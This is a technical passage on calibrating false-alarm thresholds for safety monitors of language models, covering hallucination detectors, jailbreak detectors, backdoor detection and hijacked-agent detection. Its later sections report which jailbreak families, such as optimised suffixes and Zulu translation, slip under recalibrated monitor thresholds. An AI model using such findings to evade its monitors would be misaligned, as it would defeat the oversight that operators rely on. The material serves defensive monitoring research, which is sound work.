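A real sample of 2,000 leaves 100 excesses. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√(number of excesses) in large samples, which is 0.12 here. If σ stayed the same and the estimate of ξ were one standard error too low, τ would be about 28 and the true false-positive rate would be 0.041%, four times the budget. If the estimate were one standard error too high, τ would be about 63 and the rate would be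 0.002%. In practice, errors in σ tend to offset part of this, but a false-positive rate a few times above or below the budget is still quite possible.

The computed threshold also depends on *u*. The next table shows this for Gaussian scores and unlimited data, when the operator again matches the mean and variance of the excesses. The budget is 0.01%, so the correct threshold is 3.72 standard deviations above the mean.

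| Position of *u* | Fitted ξ | τ | True FPR | Excesses in a sample of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | −0.16 | 3.57 | 0.018% | 200 |
| 95th percentile | −0.13 | 3.65 | 0.013% | 100 |
| 99th percentile | −0.09 | 3.71 | 0.010% | 20 |

If *u* is too low, scores that don't yet follow the tail formula bias the alarm threshold. Raising *u* enough removes this bias but leaves few scores to estimate σ and ξ from. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing *u*. They suggest keeping at least about 20 scores above *u*, and they advise against using the same percentile for all sample sizes, because a larger sample should use a smaller fraction of its scores.

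The standard check on the cut-off *u* is to repeat the fit over a range of values. If the generalized Pareto distribution fits above one value of *u*, it should also fit above every higher one, with the same ξ and σ changing linearly. The operator needs τ to stay steady across these fits. In more than a century of summer rainfall records from Padua, Belzile and Davison found that the estimated shape varied a good deal with *u*, while the maximum-likelihood estimate of the hundred-year rainfall hardly changed. If τ keeps climbing as *u* rises, as in the table, the operator should distrust the lower values.

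*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) recommends deciding on such checks before looking at the results, and adds tests of whether the data suit the method and whether the fitted curve matches the tail. These checks can reject a bad fit, but passing them doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls an extreme-value threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee", and Alcarria and colleagues say much the same about their α.

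Checks on the sample cannot reveal a kind of request that the sample lacks. Suppose one normal request in 2,000 is in a rare language and scores far above the rest. A sample of 2,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of these requests, and the fitted tail would then reflect only the other languages. The true false-positive rate would be at least 0.05%, five times the budget of 0.01%. Testing the threshold on fresh examples would expose the error, but confirming with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% takes 29,956 normal examples with no false alarms. An operator with that many examples could use the order-statistic rule instead of extrapolating. Extrapolation is therefore most useful for setting a temporary threshold while the operator collects more normal examples.

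*Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) applies the same theory to error limits too strict for the number of examples available. It too finds that choosing how many top scores to fit is "not straightforward in practice", although the theory guarantees that a suitable number exists.

### Ties and samples that are too small

When a score takes only a few values, many cases can tie at the threshold. In the earlier semantic entropy example, where τ is 0.95, an alarm on scores strictly above τ flags 3% of normal questions, while an alarm on scores at or above τ flags 9%.

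The rank-based rules require the strict comparison. Ties can then only lower the true rate, and Gao shows that the Beta distribution is an upper bound. If the software uses the wrong comparison sign, that bound is no longer guaranteed. Gao found this kind of error in an earlier version of the study's code, but correcting it changed no decisions because no test score equalled a threshold.

To use the full 5% budget, an operator could flag a random third of the cases that score exactly 0.95, which would add two percentage points to the 3%. The same question might then raise an alarm one day and not the next, which is hard to explain to a user whose request the system has blocked.

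Small samples limit the available rates in a similar way. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), which looks for anomalies in texts collected over time, compares each person with a reference group. With 28 people in the group, p-values come in steps of 1/29, so the highest rate within a 10% budget is 2/29, or 6.9%. In some of its smaller groups, even the lowest possible p-value was above the budget, so no text could have raised an alarm.

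When there are too few normal cases to calibrate a threshold, the operator should not set one. Gao faced this with an activation probe on an agent that used a web browser. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 independent normal cases were available for calibration. At 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 for a 5% false-positive budget and 29 for a 10% budget. A threshold at the highest of the 23 scores would have had a 31% chance of exceeding the 5% budget and a 9% chance of exceeding the 10% budget. Gao therefore set the threshold to infinity and reported that the probe had no valid alarm, because a detector that never raises an alarm has a false-positive rate of zero however good or bad it is.

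If fewer than 30 scores exceed the preliminary cut-off, or the fit fails, Alcarria and colleagues' software uses the plain percentile. This always produces a threshold, but the threshold has no safety margin when the data are scarcest. Operators with too few examples can also accept a larger budget or a higher δ, or merge groups that have separate thresholds. Dividing 600 examples equally among ten languages leaves 60 for each, one more than the minimum for a 5% budget.

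The final table matches the rules to the number of independent normal examples, using 95% confidence for the order-statistic rule. "Conformal" means the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The table omits the Gaussian and chi-square rules because adding examples cannot correct a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape.

| Independent normal examples | Budget 5% | Budget 1% | Budget 0.1% | Budget 0.01% |
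|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 59 | Conformal, from 19 examples | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| 59 to 298 | Order-statistic | Conformal, from 99 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 299 to 2,994 | Order-statistic | Order-statistic | Conformal, from 999 | Temporary extreme-value threshold, from about 1,000 |
| 2,995 to 29,955 | Order-statistic | Order-statistic | Order-statistic | Conformal, from 9,999; below that, a temporary extreme-value threshold |
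| 29,956 or more | Order-statistic; the plain percentile is almost the same | Order-statistic | Order-statistic | Order-statistic |

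## Calibrating on unlabelled traffic, with a few labels, or with several signals

The rules for computing a threshold require a set of normal examples, but many operators have only an unchecked log of real traffic that includes some problem cases.

### The ceiling on detection

Suppose a share γ (gamma) of the logged traffic is bad, and the operator sets the threshold τ so that a share α of everything in the log scores above it. Some of the flagged cases are bad and the rest are normal:

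α = γ × TPR + (1 − γ) × FPR

The FPR can't be negative, so the TPR has a ceiling:

TPR ≤ α/γ

If 5% of the traffic is bad and the threshold flags 1%, the TPR can't exceed 20% even if every alarm is correct, because there are five times as many problems as alarms.

| Share of traffic that is bad | Highest possible TPR, 1% flagged | Highest possible TPR, 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
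| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 27% | 3.7% | 18.5% |
| 78% | 1.3% | 6.4% |

The ceiling matters a great deal for false answers, which can be common, and hardly at all for jailbreaks that make up one request in 10,000. Villani and colleagues tested hallucination detectors on 80 combinations of a model and a question set, where the median share of wrong answers was 27% and the highest was 78%.

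If the detector flags bad cases more often than normal ones, the equation also puts the FPR below α, so hidden problems in the log lead to too few alarms. The threshold still suits an operator who chose α as the share of traffic reviewers have time to check. An operator who could accept false alarms on 1% of normal cases loses detections for no benefit. If 5% of the traffic is bad and a threshold with an FPR of 1% catches 60% of the problems, it flags 3.95% of the traffic. This operator should therefore set τ near the 96th percentile of the log instead of the 99th.

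### Correcting for hidden problems

To get an FPR of α, the operator has to flag a share (1 − γ)α + γ × TPR of the log, where γ is the share of the log that is bad. If 5% is bad and the target FPR is 1%, the operator has to flag between 0.95% of the log, if the threshold catches no problems, and 5.95%, if it catches them all. The operator can't measure the TPR from unlabelled scores, so any correction has to assume something about where the problems' scores fall.

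Trimming assumes that the problems have the highest scores. The operator discards the top 5% of scores and sets τ at the 99th percentile of the rest, which flags 5.95% of the traffic. If the assumption holds, the threshold is exactly right. If the detector can't tell problems from normal cases, the FPR is 5.95%, about six times the budget.

A robust estimate replaces the mean and standard deviation with quantities that a few extreme scores barely affect, usually the median and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying that distance by 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation for Gaussian data. Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of the traffic consists of problems whose scores have a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. The three-standard-deviation rule gives a τ of 4.18 and catches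 43% of the problems, while the robust version gives 3.26 and catches 77%.

The robust version uses the middle of the distribution to predict the tail, so it depends even more on the distribution being Gaussian. On the log-normal scores from the previous section, with no problems in the data, it would flag 9.7% of normal cases, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary rule.

An operator with a small clean sample can estimate the bad share instead. If 1% of clean cases and 4% of the traffic score above some cut-off, then at least (4 − 1)/(100 − 1), or 3.0%, of the traffic is bad. This assumes that the normal traffic resembles the clean sample. Unfamiliar but harmless requests from a new product feature would produce the same excess. The true share could also be much higher, because some bad cases may score below the cut-off. Labelling a random sample avoids both difficulties but gives a rough estimate.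 Ten bad cases out of 200 suggest a share of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 9.0%. Even an exact value of γ would not determine the TPR.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani and colleagues designed their Calibrated Entropy Score to work with or without labels. The software pools the token entropies from many answers into one reference distribution. Let *F*(*z*) be the share of these tokens with an entropy of at most *z*. The score for a new answer is

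CES = √[*F*(mean entropy) × *F*(maximum entropy)]

Suppose an answer's mean entropy is 0.5 nats and its maximum is 1.6. If 90% of the reference tokens are at or below 0.5 and 99% are at or below 1.6, the score is √(0.90 × 0.99), or 0.94. Higher scores are more suspicious. Because *F* describes single tokens and not whole answers, a score of 0.94 doesn't mean that 6% of normal answers score higher. The operator still has to calibrate a threshold.

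In the labelled version, a person or a language model judges the answers, and only the correct ones go into the reference distribution. The unlabelled version uses every answer.

The tests covered six open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and four OpenAI models, on eight question sets that included trivia, biomedicine, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Each combination of model and question set had up to 500 answers. Both versions of the score had a median AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.652 for plain mean entropy, so the reference distribution and the maximum added almost nothing to the median. Results for the unlabelled version ranged from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.79. Several methods that sample ten answers to each question did no better overall, so the score performs well for the computation it needs. The score's results may be slightly optimistic,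 because the tests used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to evaluate the score.

Villani and colleagues also replaced up to half of the reference tokens with tokens from hallucinated answers. The median AUROC went from 0.6531 to 0.6533. They attribute this to the large overlap between the two entropy distributions. But AUROC depends only on how the answers rank, and changing *F* shifts all the answers' scores similarly. A score based on the mean alone would keep the same ranking with almost any reference distribution. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contamination doesn't spoil the ranking, but it doesn't test how contamination affects the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

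The theory doesn't settle this either. Villani and colleagues prove that if the estimated distribution is within ε of the traffic's true distribution, it is within ε + γ of the distribution for correct answers. With γ at 5% and ε at 1%, the error can be 6 percentage points, so a cut-off that 1% of reference tokens exceed could be one that 7% of normal tokens exceed. Their bound on the resulting error in the score is √(2 × 0.06), or 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tighter version gives 0.13 when both values of *F* are at least 0.9.

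These are worst cases. Mixing in a share γ of hallucinated tokens shifts the distribution by γ times the largest gap between the two distributions, and the median of that gap in the experiments was 0.10. At that median, with 27% of tokens from hallucinated answers, the shift would be at most 2.7 points, far below the bound of 27 points but still above a 1% budget.

The paper also has a bound on false alarms, which assumes that the tokens in an answer are independent:

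FPR ≤ exp[−2*m*(μ − μ₀)² / (ln *V*)²]

Here *m* is the number of tokens, *V* the vocabulary size, μ₀ the mean entropy of normal tokens and μ the mean entropy that corresponds to the threshold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a threshold half a nat above the normal mean, the bound for a ten-token answer is 96%. The bound falls to 1% at about 1,220 tokens, but the median answer length in these question sets was between 4 and 15 tokens.

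Since the real answers were too short to test the bound, Villani and colleagues made artificial ones by drawing tokens at random from the pool. Both error rates fell from roughly 30–40% at ten tokens to below 0.1% by 1,000. Random draws mix tokens from easy and hard questions, so every long artificial answer has nearly the same mean. A real answer to a hard question may have high entropy throughout, so extra length won't bring its mean down to the overall average. They report a median correlation of only 0.06 between neighbouring tokens in an answer, but that figure measures variation around the answer's own mean, so it doesn't capture differences between answers.

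Villani and colleagues say that operators can compare scores across models and tasks without recalibrating the threshold, but their experiments used a separate reference distribution for each combination of model and question set. Operators would therefore have to collect new answers for each new model or task. The maximum still rises with length. If tokens are independent, *F*(maximum entropy) averages *m*/(*m* + 1) for *m* tokens, which is 0.83 for five tokens and 0.99 for a hundred.

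### Conformal thresholds on unlabelled responses

Conformal methods can set a threshold from unlabelled responses with a proven guarantee, but the guarantee covers the share of all responses that the system keeps. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, developed such a method for models that return only text. It samples several responses to a question, turns each into a vector of length 1 with a separate text encoder, and scores how little each response agrees with the others:

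score = 1 − √(Σ cos² θ) / √*n*

The sum is over the angles θ between the response and each of the *n* responses, including itself. If three of four responses are identical and the fourth is at right angles to them, the three each score 0.13 and the fourth scores 0.50.

The software scores the responses to many earlier questions in this way and pools the scores. With 99 earlier questions and a target of 5%, it sets the threshold so that about 4% of the pooled scores exceed it. If the questions are exchangeable, a new response falls below the threshold with probability at least 95%. This guarantee covers right and wrong responses together, so the method limits flags to 5% of all responses, and the share of wrong responses it can remove is still at most α/γ. If 27% of responses are wrong, flagging 5% of all responses removes at most 18.5% of the wrong ones.

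On most question sets, the method kept close to the target share of responses. On NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions, it kept 88.98% instead of 95%, so it discarded more than twice as many as planned. Pang and colleagues attribute this to small sets of similar responses, which produce many near-ties. On every question set, the discarded responses were further from the reference answers than the kept ones, partly because the researchers had added artificial outliers to the responses.

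In an extension called conformal alignment, the operator uses reference answers during calibration but not afterwards. For each calibration question, the software finds the lowest strictness at which the worst of the discarded responses are worse than the worst of the kept ones by a chosen margin. It then picks a strictness that was enough for about 95% of the questions. The proof requires any question that passes at one strictness to pass at every higher one. Pang and colleagues assume this, but it can be false. A question may pass when the software discards one terrible response but fail when it also discards three good ones, because the good ones can dilute the discarded group.

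### Using a few labels

A few labels can remove the contamination ceiling. Only the highest normal scores determine the threshold, so reviewers don't have to check the whole sample. Suppose the operator draws 1,000 independent requests and reviewers work down from the highest score until they have found five normal ones. Setting τ at the fifth-highest normal score gives the same threshold as applying the order-statistic rule to a fully labelled sample. If at least 913 of the requests are normal, the operator can be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 1%. If 50 are bad, reviewers need to check at most 55. However, mislabelling a high-scoring bad request as normal raises the threshold.

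Labelled problems can also show what fraction of problems an existing threshold catches. If it catches 14 out of 20, the estimated TPR is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. That is precise enough to tell a useful detector from a useless one, but not to choose between two similar thresholds. Finding the 20 problems may be the hardest part, because if one request in 10,000 is a problem, reviewers would have to check about 200,000 random requests. Labels from reviewed alarms are easier to get, but they only measure precision, because reviewers don't see the problems that raised no alarm.

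With labels for both right and wrong answers, the operator can aim for a target error rate among accepted answers. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) do this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. Their system withholds an answer if its risk score is above a threshold. They choose the highest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers in the calibration set at or below the target.

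Meeting this target depends on the base rate as well as the detector. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong and the system withholds 20% of the right ones. To keep errors among accepted answers to 10%, it has to withhold 79% of the wrong ones. If harder questions later raise the share of wrong answers to 50%, and the detector's TPR and FPR stay the same, the error rate among accepted answers rises to 21%.

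The calibration sets were also small, at about 150 questions for each model and dataset. If the threshold accepts 60 answers and three are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. Even that upper bound is too optimistic, because the software searched for a threshold that met the target on those same questions. Phillips and colleagues don't claim a conformal guarantee.

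The entropy scores could not meet some error targets. On biomedical questions with Ministral 8B, thresholds tuned for strict targets let through far more errors than intended. This happens because the model gives some wrong answers confidently. With Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, for example, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of exactly zero. If 60 answers tie at zero and nine are wrong, the system must either accept all 60, with an error rate of 15%, or withhold every answer.

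Phillips and colleagues therefore added a supervised probe, trained on about 700 labelled questions to predict from the prompt's activations whether the answer would be correct. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured the gap between the actual and target error rates, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. The probe reduced this gap in eight combinations when the original score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, but in only five when it was semantic entropy. With Qwen3-4B on biomedical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy increased the average gap from 20 to 39 percentage points. Each test used about 150 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the results don't support adding a probe to semantic entropy as a general rule.

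Whether a detector is still label-free depends on what the labels change. Using labels to check the TPR changes nothing unless the operator then adjusts the threshold. If people remove problems from the calibration set, the score stays label-free but the threshold depends on their judgement. Tuning the threshold to a target error rate uses labelled failures directly, so the detector as a whole is supervised even if its score is plain entropy. It is also supervised if the operator uses labelled problems to choose the layer, the direction of the alarm or the weights for combining signals.

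### Sharing one budget among several signals

An operator may want to run an entropy score, a distance score and a drift score together. Their false alarms add up like those of repeated checks on one task. With each score flagging 5% of normal cases, the three together would flag 14.3% if they were independent and 5% if they all flagged the same cases.

The simplest remedy is again to split the budget, giving each signal 1.67%, which is safe however the signals are correlated. The shares can be unequal, so a signal that the operator trusts could get 3% and the others 1% each. Splitting requires more calibration data. For the order-statistic rule to hold for all three thresholds at 95% confidence, the operator has to divide the 5% chance of failure among them as well as the budget. With equal shares, this raises the minimum from 59 normal examples to 244.

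Splitting ignores cases in which several signals are moderately high at once. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, take these into account by combining conformal p-values. Their method computes a p-value for each of *K* signals, sorts them from lowest to highest, and raises an alarm if for any *j* the *j*-th p-value is at most

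α × *j* / [*K* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*) × (1 + ε)]

The sum in the denominator allows for any dependence between the signals, and ε is a margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With three signals, a 5% budget and no margin, the limits are 0.9%, 1.8% and 2.7%. P-values of 2.0%, 2.5% and 2.6% raise an alarm because all three are below 2.7%, although none is low enough to raise one under the split budget. P-values of 1.2%, 50% and 60% raise an alarm under the split budget but not under this rule.

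A third option is to combine the signals into a joint score and calibrate one threshold on it. The score could be the average of the standardised signals, the lowest p-value or a Mahalanobis distance. Any correlation between the signals is already present in the normal examples, so the threshold can use the whole budget, provided the calibration examples are separate from those used to build the score.

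The table gives the actual false-positive rates for three signals with a 5% budget and unlimited calibration data.

| Rule | Independent signals | Identical signals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate alarms at 5% each | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| Split budget, 1.67% each | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Combined p-values with the correction | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| One threshold on a joint score | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The correction for dependence makes the alarm much more conservative in both columns. With the seven signals that Li and colleagues used, it divides the false-alarm rate by about 2.6, so an operator who sets α to 10% would get about 3.9%.

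A Mahalanobis distance can also detect unusual combinations of signals. Suppose two standardised signals have a correlation of 0.9 on normal data. If both are at 1.5, the distance is 1.5. If one is at 1.5 and the other at −1.5, the distance is 6.7, although neither would raise an alarm by itself at a 5% budget. Such a disagreement may still be harmless.

Li and colleagues tested their rule on seven scores. Six measure how much the meanings of 20 sampled answers differ, and the seventh, lexical similarity, measures how much their wording overlaps. Like semantic entropy, all seven are likely to miss a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. Li and colleagues calibrated mostly on 1,000 prompts for which nearly all the sampled answers matched the reference answer, so the rule needs labels for normal cases but no examples of hallucinations. They compared the rule with each score alone,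 averaging and a majority vote, all at an actual false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows the share of hallucination-prone prompts that each method caught.

| Questions and model | Best single score | Average | Majority vote | Combined p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, Llama-2-13B | 71.8% | 75.5% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| HaluEval, Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 63.9% | 35.3% | 16.1% | 44.2% |
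| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7% | 11.4% | 13.0% | 18.2% |
| CoQA, Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 4.7% | 35.2% | 40.7% |

On HaluEval, a collection of general questions, every method of combining the scores beat the best single score, and the methods performed about equally well. On the mathematics questions in GSM8K and on CoQA with the reasoning model Qwen3-4B, some of the scores did worse than chance. Combining p-values reduced the harm from these scores more than averaging or voting did, but lexical similarity alone caught many more hallucinations.

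An operator without labels wouldn't have known to rely on lexical similarity. On trivia questions with Mistral-7B, lexical similarity caught no hallucinations at the same false-alarm rate, despite an AUROC of 0.86, while combined p-values caught 87%. This protection against a very bad choice may matter more than the best result on any one dataset when an operator can't tell which signals work on the current traffic.

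Learning the weights from labels doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Phillips and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to semantic entropy and their probe's output. The two signals had rank correlations between 0.34 and 0.54 on trivia questions. The combination had a higher AUROC than either signal alone for Qwen and Gemma, but a lower one than semantic entropy alone for Llama (0.863 against 0.884) and Ministral (0.796 against 0.823). The regression may have given the probe too much weight, because they fitted it on the same questions they used to train the probe, where the probe does better than it would on new questions.

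## Testing a fixed threshold on new kinds of traffic

A calculated threshold stays within its false-alarm budget only if new normal traffic resembles the calibration examples, and the operator can't tell from those examples whether it does. To find out, the operator has to fix the threshold and run the detector on new traffic like the real service's. When researchers tried this in 2026 with several jailbreak detectors, false-alarm rates were often two to five times the budget. Even thresholds that stayed within the budget missed most attacks of some kinds.

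### Running the test

Before the test, the operator fixes the model version, the reference data, the score formula, the alarm unit, the threshold τ and anything else that can affect a decision. The test cases must not overlap with the reference or calibration data. Requests from the same user or template should all go into the same set, because near-copies of calibration examples in the test set make a threshold look more reliable than it is. Someone also has to label the test cases, even if the detector needs no labels.

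The detector then runs once on the test data. If the operator adjusts τ after seeing the results, the test data has become calibration data, so the new threshold needs to be tested on unseen data.

The results should give the realised FPR for each source of normal traffic, the TPR for each kind of problem, and the number of cases behind each rate. A detector with a true FPR of 1% will raise between 1 and 10 false alarms on 500 normal prompts about 98% of the time, so a realised rate of 2% doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong. If a detector catches 14 of 19 attacks of one kind, its true TPR for that kind could be from 49% to 91%.

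The software should count the alarms at τ directly. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, checked the published results for DonkeyRail, a classifier that looks for malicious instructions an AI agent has copied into its replies. The code behind those results estimated the error rates by interpolating between other thresholds, which gave wrong figures for all 21 versions of the classifier. For one version, the published false positive rate was 50.0%, but a direct count gave 23 false alarms in 1,500 cases, or 1.5%.

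### Three reasons a threshold fails

Gao distinguishes three problems that can make a threshold useless. The first is too few calibration cases. The order-statistic rule then either yields no valid threshold or sets τ so high that most of the budget goes unused.

A detector can also fail because its scores don't separate problems from normal cases well enough at the chosen budget. The threshold τ may be accurate, but too many problems score below it. More calibration data makes τ more precise without moving it much, so the detector still misses them.

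Normal traffic in deployment can also score higher or lower than the calibration examples did. More examples from the same source don't help, because they only make the estimate more precise for the calibration traffic.

A low TPR can result from any of these. To find the cause, the operator can calculate a second threshold from the test data, set so that a share α of the normal test cases exceed it. This threshold is only for diagnosis, since it has not been tested on independent data. If it also catches few problems, the detector's scores don't separate problems from normal cases well enough. If it catches many more than τ did, the low TPR came from the calibration.

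### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read internal signals. MTK tracks a prompt's nearest neighbours through the layers, GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, HiddenDetect measures how closely the hidden states match a direction associated with refusals, and the fourth is a supervised linear probe. The baseline was windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable stretches of the prompt's text are and doesn't need internal signals. Several of the detectors use examples of malicious prompts, so the study covers thresholds on internal signals in general, not only label-free ones.

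They ran each detector on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each combination of detector and model, they set a threshold for a 5% FPR using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then tested that threshold on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of prompts from real users. The table shows the realised FPR on ToxicChat.

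| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On a service with a million normal requests a day, MTK on Llama-2 would raise 236,000 false alarms instead of the intended 50,000. Results on WildChat were similar, with 19 of the 20 combinations exceeding the intended false alarm rate.

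The likeliest explanation for these high FPRs is a mismatch between curated and real prompts. Chance doesn't explain most of the excess. With 200 calibration prompts and 500 test prompts from the same source, the realised FPR would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher. The small calibration set wasn't the cause either, because when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the realised FPR was lower than with Dolly. Removing WildChat prompts that contained obvious jailbreak wording also made little difference.

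Earlier tests of MTK had not revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, reported that it flagged 5% of ordinary prompts from Dolly and 2% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from OR-Bench. But MTK's benign anchors come partly from the same two collections. Prompts from those collections are likely to look more normal than a real user's, even when they differ from the anchors themselves.

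The low threshold had also made detection look better than it was. nanoGCG is an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught 39 of 42 nanoGCG prompts (93%), close to the 95% that Zhang and colleagues had reported. After Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK caught 18 of the 42 (43%). Averaged over all twelve attack families, the TPR fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The realised FPR also fell, from 23.6% to 5.4%.

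Using real prompts for calibration helps, but different groups of users can still produce different scores. Thresholds transferred between ToxicChat and WildChat better than they did from Dolly, though not exactly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that monitors calibrated to flag 1% of WildChat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. Thresholds strict enough to flag only 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M flagged just 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat.

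### A mismatch can leave separation intact or destroy it

Sometimes only the normal level of the score changes. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a label-free way to detect backdoors in services that use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. A triggered backdoor usually makes the main model reject more of these tokens, because the draft model is unlikely to predict the attacker's response.

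On clean requests, the acceptance rate averaged about 0.83 for mathematics problems and 0.68 for summaries, where the text can continue in more ways, so a threshold that suits mathematics could flag many clean summaries. Within each task, though, the signal separated triggered requests from clean ones, with an AUROC of 1.000 for mathematics, 0.979 for chat, 0.965 for code and 0.874 for summaries. Setting a separate threshold for each task would therefore solve most of the problem.

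In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, a change of data also stopped detectors from separating hijacked agents from normal ones. They trained several detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, which has different tools and attacks. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing, although one of these detectors had reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. Recalibration could have restored the transferred detectors' false-alarm rate, but their alarms would still have been uninformative.

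Unfamiliar tools can also change which detector does best. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some tools from their detectors and measured the share of tool calls that still involved a known tool. The ranking of the detectors changed when that share was near 50% and reversed when it was lower. One reason was that a detector represented every unknown tool with an input it had never seen during training. An operator who expects users to add tools should therefore test detectors with some tools left out of training.

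Setting a stricter threshold on the old data doesn't necessarily keep false alarms within budget on new data. In *CyberCane*, a 2026 study of phishing detectors, the trained baselines had a 1% false-alarm budget but flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of legitimate emails from a newer collection. The study also tested thresholds high enough to avoid every false alarm on the validation data, but the best of these baselines still flagged 8.9% of the new legitimate emails.

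When a threshold gives more false alarms on new traffic than it did in calibration, it can be hard to tell whether the traffic is different or the calibration set had too few independent examples. Xiao raised DonkeyRail's threshold until it gave no false alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. On new request templates and document formats, DonkeyRail flagged 15 of 192 replies (7.8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (35.9%) from the other. If the calibration replies were independent, the absence of false alarms would put the true FPR at no more than 1.5%, with 95% confidence. But the replies came from only 24 templates. Treating each template as one independent example raises that limit to 11.7%, so a shortage of templates could explain the first model's result but not the second's.

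### Attacks just below the threshold

Recalibrating MTK on ToxicChat brought its realised FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the intended 5%, but detection was still uneven. Each cell in the next table gives the AUROC followed by the TPR at the recalibrated threshold.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA: template and optimised suffix | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
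| Zulu: request translated into Zulu | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| AutoDAN: evolved jailbreak template | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| DrAttack: request split into parts | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| PAIR: request refined by another model | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |
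| Mean of all twelve families | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |

The SAA result for Llama-2 shows how a high AUROC can occur with a low TPR. If every attack in a family had the same score, the AUROC would equal the share of normal prompts with lower scores. With an AUROC of 0.942, 5.8% of normal prompts would score higher than the attacks. A threshold that allowed fewer false alarms than this would catch no attacks, while one just below the attacks' score would catch them all.

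The real scores came close to this pattern. Loosening the threshold raised the realised FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% and the TPR from 11.4% to 100%. Out of 500 normal prompts and 500 attacks, only 11 normal prompts but 443 attacks scored between the two thresholds. If both groups' scores had been Gaussian with equal spread, and the AUROC had still been 0.942, a threshold with a 5% FPR would have caught about 72% of the attacks.

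This makes the TPR very sensitive to the choice of calibration examples. With 1,000 calibration prompts, chance alone typically shifts the true FPR of a 5% threshold by about 0.7 percentage points, and even a small shift could change how many SAA attacks the detector catches on Llama-2. An operator who could tolerate an 8% FPR might catch them all, but raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% would add 22,000 false alarms per million normal requests. On Llama-3, where the TPR was 0.2%, Tehabsim and colleagues describe the failure as stable.

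The 500 SAA prompts all contained essentially the same harmful request with different suffixes, which might have explained why their scores were so similar. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a set of 850 different requests with the same kind of template and suffix. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Removing the suffix raised detection to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so the suffix evidently made the requests harder for MTK to detect. On Vicuna, detection rose only to 6.7%, so something other than the suffix must have caused most of the misses.

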